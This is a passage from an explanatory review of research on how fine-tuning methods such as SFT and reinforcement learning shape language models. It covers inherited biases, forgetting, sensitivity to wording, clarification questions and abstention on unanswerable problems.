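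This definition answers the critics fairly well. A model may need a lot of information to reach 95% on a task but very little to reach 75%, and small changes can be made outside the output layer. But the definition measures only what a model needs to score well, so it can't show that fine-tuning is harmless. An instruction never to ask questions is very short, yet it would ruin a model's handling of ambiguous prompts. In the study by Dierking and colleagues, 48 updates cut Llama's multiple-choice steerability from 88% to 27%.

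### Weaknesses from pretraining

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) directly tested whether fine-tuned models inherit their biases from pretraining. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which a treatment with a "90% survival rate" seems better than one with a "10% mortality rate". In a language model, the framing effect is a form of sensitivity to wording.

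They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of the two instruction datasets that other developers had used for these models, repeating every combination with three random seeds. Models that shared a dataset should have similar biases if the biases came from the instruction data, whereas models that shared a base model should have similar biases if they came from pretraining.

The base model mattered more than the instruction data. Grouping the models by base model scored 0.10, compared with 0.03 for instruction data and 0.01 for random grouping, on a scale where 1 means the groups are perfectly separate and values near 0 mean they overlap heavily. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. But even 0.10 is low, so the base model leaves much of the variation unexplained.

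A bias can also count as inherited here even if the base model barely shows it. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true, OLMo scored 0.00 before its original fine-tuning and 0.53 after, while T5 went from 0.03 to 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out, but the same scores would also fit a bias that instruction training creates in almost any base model. None of their controlled runs used preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

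### The reward, the imitation or the data

To separate the effect of a reward from that of SFT, researchers have to train the same model on the same prompts with each method. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor*, training dozens of versions of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. Among versions that had learned the new task equally well, reinforcement learning left scores on six older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially.

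The team traced the difference to how much each method changed the model. Forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy experiment.

The toy experiment shows why SFT can move a model further from its original behaviour than reinforcement learning does. A small network had to label a picture of an even digit with any even digit, and a picture of an odd digit with any odd one. Reinforcement learning strengthened whichever correct labels the network already tended to give. SFT pushed it towards the particular labels in the dataset, which could be very different. When the researchers chose correct labels as close as possible to the network's original outputs, the network forgot even less with SFT than with reinforcement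 learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

Training on answers close to the model's own, with or without a reward, therefore seems to be what protects old abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports similar results for language models, including less forgetting when SFT used answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Forgetting was less closely linked to KL divergence in that study (a correlation of 0.52), and models with higher divergence didn't always forget more.

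These findings fit the loss of variety in Olmo 3, most of which came during SFT on other models' answers. They are also evidence against the idea that rewards are especially destructive. But the older benchmarks in *RL's Razor* tested skills such as general knowledge, common sense and programming, on questions the model should answer. A model can keep those skills and stop responding that a problem is unsolvable, as the models of Shi and colleagues did after reinforcement learning on solvable mathematics.

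The selection of training questions explains much of that result, since adding unanswerable problems and rewarding refusal on them largely reversed it in the larger models. The SFT, DPO and RLHF runs of Dierking and colleagues also all used one-sided data. The reward still matters, because one that scores only correctness gives no credit for asking for clarification or abstaining.

### Which explanation fits which prompt

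Fine-tuned models inherit much of the gap on prompts from a new domain, since Llama's base model was already much worse on news than on Reddit posts. Test artefacts are also common, but they can raise fine-tuned models' scores as easily as lower them. Preference tuning did lower Olmo's scores on cooking questions, and mathematics training lowered some models' scores in other subjects. The training may have removed these abilities or only masked them, and neither study tried a repair that would show which. The work on forgetting suggests trying to recover the old performance before concluding that it is lost.

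Sensitivity to wording seems to come mostly from the base model and the tests. Base models are already sensitive, and both rigid scoring and measures such as POSIX can exaggerate the problem. Fine-tuning sometimes adds to it, as with Choi's 8-billion-parameter model. That model still ranked passages well under most wordings, so fine-tuning more plausibly masked its ability than removed it.

To handle an ambiguous prompt, a model must notice the second reading and mention it. GPT-4.1 could distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones to some extent but almost never asked about them, which suggests that the ability is masked. The failure is also partly inherited, since the model that Li, Wu and Meng trained asked no questions even before it received any reward. One-sided fine-tuning could also make a model harder to steer toward the reading a user states. However, Dierking and colleagues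 tested opposing values, and switching between two meanings of "Georgia" may be easier.

The case that fine-tuning causes failures is strongest for underspecified prompts. Checkpoints and controlled runs both show abstention falling during reinforcement learning on answerable problems. Masking fits best here, because models often mention that a fact is missing before inventing it, and a reminder in the prompt restores much of the abstention without any training. The recovery Shi and colleagues achieved is weaker evidence of masking. Their models seldom refused even before reinforcement learning, so they may have learned most of their refusing from the unanswerable problems. Reward-based training also doesn't cause every such failure, since Tülu 3's sharpest early decline, on questions with missing context, came during SFT.
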